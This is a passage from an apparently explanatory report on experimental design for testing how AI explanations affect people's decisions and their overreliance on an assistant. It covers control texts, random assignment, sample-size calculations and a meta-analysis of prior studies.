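| Assistant's mistake | Score of A | Score of B | Recommendation | Explanation that states the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 7.1 | B | – |
| Overestimates B's repair costs (rates B 4 on cost) | 5.2 | 4.3 | A | Rationale |
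| Thinks the grant will arrive too late for B | 5.2 | Ruled out | A | Plan justification |
| Gives waiting times a weight of 0.7 | 6.8 | 5.9 | A | Value disclosure |

The other explanations may still hint that something is wrong, for example if the facts in a rationale clearly favour the offer that the assistant rejected. As in the test proposed for SAM's bus ticket, the three kinds of mistake should be equally common. Each participant could judge ten cases, with correct advice in seven and one mistake of each kind in the other three. Researchers should report results separately for each kind of mistake.

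Researchers can control an assistant's accuracy by planting mistakes, but these may be unusually easy to spot. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) trained a program that correctly classified 98% of used cars as worth more or less than $15,000. They then altered some of its input data so that it was wrong half the time, and made sure the errors were clear enough for people to identify. Mistakes copied from real assistants' records would make the test more realistic.

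### Six groups and a text with no useful content

A fair comparison needs six groups. The table shows shortened versions of what each group would see in a case where B is the right choice.

| Group | What participants see besides the clinic's file |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Bare recommendation | "Choose B." |
| Rationale | "Choose B. Its service contract costs less than A's." |
| Plan justification | "Choose B. Leasing it until the grant arrives keeps the clinic within its March budget." |
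| Value disclosure | "Choose B. The assistant gives cost more weight than waiting times." |
| Content-free text | "Choose B. The assistant compared both offers before making this recommendation." |

The group without AI shows whether the advice helps at all, and the group given only recommendations shows what an explanation adds. If the content-free text works as well as a rationale, people may be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

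All the texts except the bare recommendation should have the same length, layout and neutral tone. People who aren't participants can rate drafts for clarity and friendliness beforehand, so that researchers can correct differences. But texts of equal length may not contain equal information. Stating a weight takes one sentence, so the rest of a 60-word value disclosure would have to explain what the weight means.

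*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared real explanations with content-free ones. In the experiment, 189 people practised choosing the best ages for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each answer, everyone saw the best age. One group saw nothing more, another read a content-free explanation written to add no new information, and a third read an explanation of the rules behind the answer. In a later test without help, people who had read real explanations made smaller errors than those who had read content-free ones (p = 0.0025). But participants rated both kinds as equally satisfying, so a satisfaction questionnaire would not have detected the difference. Shymanski and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a system that recommended healthy choices, in which content-free explanations raised trust as much as real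 ones did.

A control text can also be an explanation borrowed from a different case, as in *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026). The borrowed text automatically matches the real explanations in style and length. The study used language models in place of human readers, so its results are weak evidence about people. In the scanner task, a borrowed explanation could mention a grant that this clinic never applied for, which might make participants reject good advice. A text that only describes the assistant's procedure avoids this problem.

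Readers can disagree with invented reasons, so these don't work as a content-free control. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group also read reasons that ChatGPT had built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer people in this group followed the AI, yet the group reported more trust in it, although only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire. Invented reasons can help test whether it matters that an explanation is faithful, but they can't show what happens when people read a text that gives no reasons.

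### Assigning people and cases

A computer should assign participants to the six groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance before they see the assistant. Chance differences can still be large in small groups. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, the people who would later read explanations judged 70% of the songs correctly before seeing the AI's answers, and the others judged 63% correctly. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance with 40 people per group, but it makes any later difference harder to interpret.

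Participants in the scanner experiment could therefore judge three cases without AI at the start, and researchers could adjust for their scores in the analysis. This takes little time and doesn't make people commit to an answer before they see advice on the same case.

Each participant should see only one kind of explanation. Someone who has read about the assistant's priorities in one case will probably remember them in the next, even if the next one comes with a rationale instead. Showing everyone every kind would need fewer people, but the effects of the different explanations would mix.

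All groups with AI should also see the same cases with the same advice, unlike in the picture-puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues. The order of the cases should be random, because an obvious mistake in the first case could make people suspicious of all the advice that follows.

### Real decisions instead of predictions

Participants should choose a scanner for the clinic rather than predict which one the assistant will recommend. Researchers often use prediction tasks to test whether people understand a system, but Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that the results may not carry over to real decisions.

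Two experiments used photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. It explained its answers either with four similar meals with known fat content or with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, people made their own decisions with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

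| Task and measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision: trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the prediction task, people trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients, but they were equally accurate with both explanations. When people made their own decisions, they trusted the ingredient list more but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. Neither the prediction task nor the trust ratings would have shown which explanation better helped people catch those mistakes.

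Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people can't predict the AI's answer without studying its explanation, but can make their own decision without reading it closely. However, they ran the tasks as separate experiments instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other. They also paid participants $2 for the prediction task and $5 for the decision task, and worded the explanations slightly differently. The reversal held when they repeated both experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the task may not be its only cause.

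Their third study suggests that even asking people to think aloud can change the result. Eleven people made their own decisions while describing their thoughts, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction task had. The group was very small, but it would still be safer to leave interviews in the scanner experiment until after the last decision.

### Payment, checks and preregistration

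Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to open the clinic's file. Cohen and colleagues paid students 10 shekels for each correct answer, with a guaranteed minimum of 20. In the scanner experiment, the bonus should depend on choosing the right offer and never on agreeing with the assistant.

The bonus also encourages participants to apply the clinic's priorities instead of their own. Without this, there would be no agreed priorities to compare with the assistant's, so a value disclosure could not help anyone reach a correct answer. But people may react more strongly to a system that conflicts with their own values, and this experiment would not measure that reaction.

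Researchers also need to check that participants noticed the difference between the conditions. After participants had judged the car prices, Matschak and colleagues asked how much they agreed with certain statements, for example that they had plenty of explanatory information. On a seven-point scale, people who had seen explanations averaged 4.24 and those who had not averaged 2.86. The groups clearly noticed a difference, although 4.24 is barely above the midpoint of the scale. The scanner experiment needs more specific questions, such as whether the assistant explained how it weighs waiting times against cost.

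Participants who answer these questions wrongly should stay in the analysis. If more people overlook a value disclosure than a rationale, removing them would leave only the most attentive readers of value disclosures, and random assignment would no longer make the groups comparable. Researchers can screen for attention before assigning people to groups.

Preregistration means publishing the plan for an experiment before collecting the data. The plan should name the main outcome, the comparisons, the sample size and the rules for excluding people. The pension experiment shows why researchers should name the main outcome in advance. Real explanations did not significantly reduce errors in the test compared with no explanation (p = 0.073), but they significantly raised people's bonuses (p = 0.036). The bonus was zero for any error of four years or more, so errors larger than that did not lower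 it further. Researchers who chose between the two measures after seeing the results could report either a success or a failure.

The main outcome of the scanner experiment would be the share of correct decisions. The experiment would also measure how often participants accept right advice and recover from wrong advice. Questions about trust and sociability would come after the last case, so that they don't affect the decisions.

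### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose rationales lead to 65% correct decisions and plan justifications to 60%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, which is called 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of seeing one that doesn't. The number of independent decisions they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40] / (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

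where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power.

Ten decisions by one person are not independent, because a careful person tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.1, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 2,790 decisions, or 280 people making ten decisions each. The six groups together need 1,680 people.

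Other aims need different numbers. The table assumes the same correlation, and three decisions per person for recovery from wrong advice.

| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect 65% against 60% accuracy | 280 |
| The same, with 20 decisions per person | 210 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold for three comparisons | 370 |
| Detect 62.5% against 60% accuracy | 1,130 |
| Detect 40% against 30% recovery from wrong advice | 140 |
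| Detect 35% against 30% recovery from wrong advice | 550 |

Doubling the number of decisions per person reduces the number of people needed by only a quarter. Even if each person made hundreds of decisions, the experiment would need nearly 150 people per group. The threshold is stricter because comparing three kinds of explanation with one another takes three tests, each of which could produce a false positive.

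The test of whether each kind of explanation exposes its own kind of mistake is less sensitive. For example, each person sees only one wrong grant date, so a group of 280 provides 280 decisions. That is enough to detect a difference in recovery of about 12 percentage points, but not a small one.

Many published experiments are much smaller. With 20 people per group and ten decisions each, as in the puzzle study, researchers could reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 19 points or more, assuming the same correlation. Cohen and colleagues did not calculate the required sample size in advance, and they advise caution about results that were not significant.

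A different design could test combinations of explanations with fewer people. Each participant would see a text with three parts, and a computer would decide separately whether each part contained the real explanation or content-free text. Of 560 people, about 280 would see a rationale and 280 would not, with the same split for plan justifications and value disclosures. Researchers could then estimate what each kind of explanation adds, averaged over the combinations of the other two. They would need about four times as many people to test whether a value disclosure helps more when a rationale accompanies it, assuming a difference of the same size.

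### Why the ranking can depend on the AI's accuracy

The best explanation for an assistant that is right 70% of the time may not be the best for one that is right 95% of the time. In the puzzle study, students who saw the AI's probabilities accepted 75.8% of its right answers and corrected 37.5% of its wrong ones. Students who saw written rationales accepted more of the right answers (84.2%) but corrected fewer of the wrong ones (16.2%). The table applies the formula for team accuracy to these rates.

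| AI accuracy | Accuracy with probabilities | Accuracy with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (as in the study) | 60.5% | 57.0% |
| 72% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| 90% | 72.0% | 77.4% |

If the rates stayed the same, rationales would lead to more correct decisions once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time, because people would have more right answers to accept and fewer wrong ones to correct.

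This threshold is only an illustration, because neither the difference in acceptance of right answers nor the difference in recovery was statistically significant. If only the difference in recovery is real, probabilities would be better at every accuracy below 100%.

The rates might also change with the AI's accuracy. People who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, and so recover from wrong advice less often. A more accurate AI's mistakes may also be harder to spot, because it no longer makes the obvious ones. Testing this requires repeating the experiment at another accuracy, for example with right advice in 90% of cases. That version would need more cases per person, because ten cases would include only one mistake.

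### Combining the experiments that already exist

Researchers can also combine many small experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; "XAI" stands for explainable AI) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them measured how often people classified cases correctly, for example when judging whether a borrower would repay a loan.

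The effect sizes are standardised, meaning that the difference between two groups is divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

| Comparison | Effect on performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

In the scanner experiment, with 60% accuracy and ten decisions per person, one standard deviation would be about 21 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be a gain of about 2 points and an effect of 0.52 would be a gain of about 11. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's advice. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.09 reliably.

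Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear random assignment, excluding participants after assignment, or selective reporting. Explanations improved performance over AI alone by 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the average effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, which is compatible with no effect.

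The ratings don't prove that poor methods caused the larger effects. The studies with a high risk of bias may also have used different tasks, and there were only four of them among the 33. When Haag compared AI with explanations against no AI, studies with a low risk of bias had the larger average effect, though the difference could be due to chance.

The meta-analysis also compared three formats of explanation with AI alone.

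| Format | Effect compared with AI alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature-based explanations had an effect significantly different from zero, but the three formats did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49). Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. The data support a weaker conclusion, that the studies have not detected a difference, because the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are so wide that either format could be noticeably better or worse than feature weights.

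The meta-analysis compares only formats of rationale, so it is of little use for choosing among rationales, plan justifications and value disclosures. Its comparison is also indirect, because the formats were mostly tested in different experiments with different tasks and AI systems. Random assignment made the groups comparable within each experiment but not across experiments.

Haag also left out studies where people predicted the AI's answer, where each person saw several kinds of support, or where explanations came only after the decision. These choices make the average easier to interpret, but they exclude most research on learning. The analysis measured only whether decisions were correct, not how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice.

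### Effects and their causes

If the scanner experiment goes well, it shows how much each text changed participants' decisions on average, with these cases and this assistant. Random assignment supports that conclusion even if nobody knows why the texts had their effects. Explaining why requires further evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign what participants thought.

In a car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues, participants judged 12 cars, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct answer after wrong advice. They conclude that explanations make an AI seem more transparent, which increases trust in its competence and makes people hold it more responsible for the result. In their model, trusting the AI more and holding it more responsible both lead people to follow more wrong advice, although perceived transparency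 also directly reduces how often they do so.

The researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the last car, so people who had followed the AI often may have justified their choices by rating it as competent. Seeing explanations was only weakly correlated with following wrong advice (0.105), and in a sample of 200 people a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The correlation between seeing explanations and correcting a wrong answer after right advice was 0.039. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that explanations changed decisions, and the researchers' account of why they might do so depends on associations between attitudes and behaviour.

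To test the role of responsibility, researchers could tell half the participants in each group that they will have to defend their choices to the clinic's board. If explanations increase overreliance by shifting responsibility to the AI, the effect should be smaller in that half.

Researchers could test possible reasons for the scanner experiment's results in the same way. Suppose value disclosures help people reject advice based on the wrong priorities. This may be because people compare the assistant's weight with the clinic's, or because any mention of priorities makes them more careful. Researchers could remove the clinic's statement of priorities from half the files, leaving people nothing to compare the assistant's weight with. If the benefit comes from the comparison, most of it should disappear in those files.

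### Other tasks, longer use and newer models

Changing the information people have can remove an explanation's effect. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* reports a 2026 experiment on counterfactual explanations, some of which gave a range of values instead of a single one. Only the explanations with ranges significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and only when participants could see all the relevant information. When the researchers hid key facts, people in every group followed the AI in most cases, at similar rates.

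Participants in the scanner experiment would have the contracts, the grant letter and the clinic's priorities in front of them, but people who consult an AI in daily life often have much less to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed two collections of real conversations with language models. In exchanges where the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, about 32% of the AI's answers mentioned research, experts or another authority. Only 1.5% contained a link or another source the user could inspect, though some sources may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

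The same study shows how much the setting can matter. Biswas and Lin used a language model to classify whether users responded to each answer by asking for evidence or confirmation (checking), disputing it (challenging), or carrying on (accepting). In one collection, visible reasoning traces were associated with relatively more challenging than checking, with a ratio of 0.88 between the checking and challenging associations. In the other collection, the ratio was 1.16, so traces were associated with relatively more checking.

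Neither ratio shows what effect traces have, because nobody assigned traces at random. The collections also contain different users and models, and people may ask different questions when a trace is available. "Accepting" includes anyone who ignored the answer or checked it elsewhere without saying so, and the records don't show what people decided afterwards. Real conversations therefore can't replace the scanner experiment, but they give a reason to repeat it with other tasks before applying its result to those tasks.

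Long-term use needs a separate experiment. In a single session, participants read ten explanations from an assistant they have just started using. After several months, a manager might skip the explanations because they all look alike, or might have learned which parts tend to contain mistakes. Researchers could have the same managers return every week and compare the effects of the explanations in the first and last sessions. They would also have to report how many managers dropped out of each group, because those who find the explanations tiresome may be the first to leave.

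A newer model can change the advice, its accuracy and the wording of the explanations all at once. Researchers who test only one model can't tell whether a result applies to rationales in general or only to that model's rationales. They could instead use explanations from several models and assign them at random within each group. If rationales beat value disclosures with every model, the result is more likely to hold for the next one. If the ranking changes from model to model, researchers would need to look at how the texts differ before recommending a kind of explanation.

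A provider could also assign explanations at random to clinics that already use its assistant. This would test the explanations with real budgets and consequences. But most purchases would have no known right answer, so the researchers would have to rely on indirect signs of a bad decision, such as cancelled orders or unexpected repair bills in the first year.
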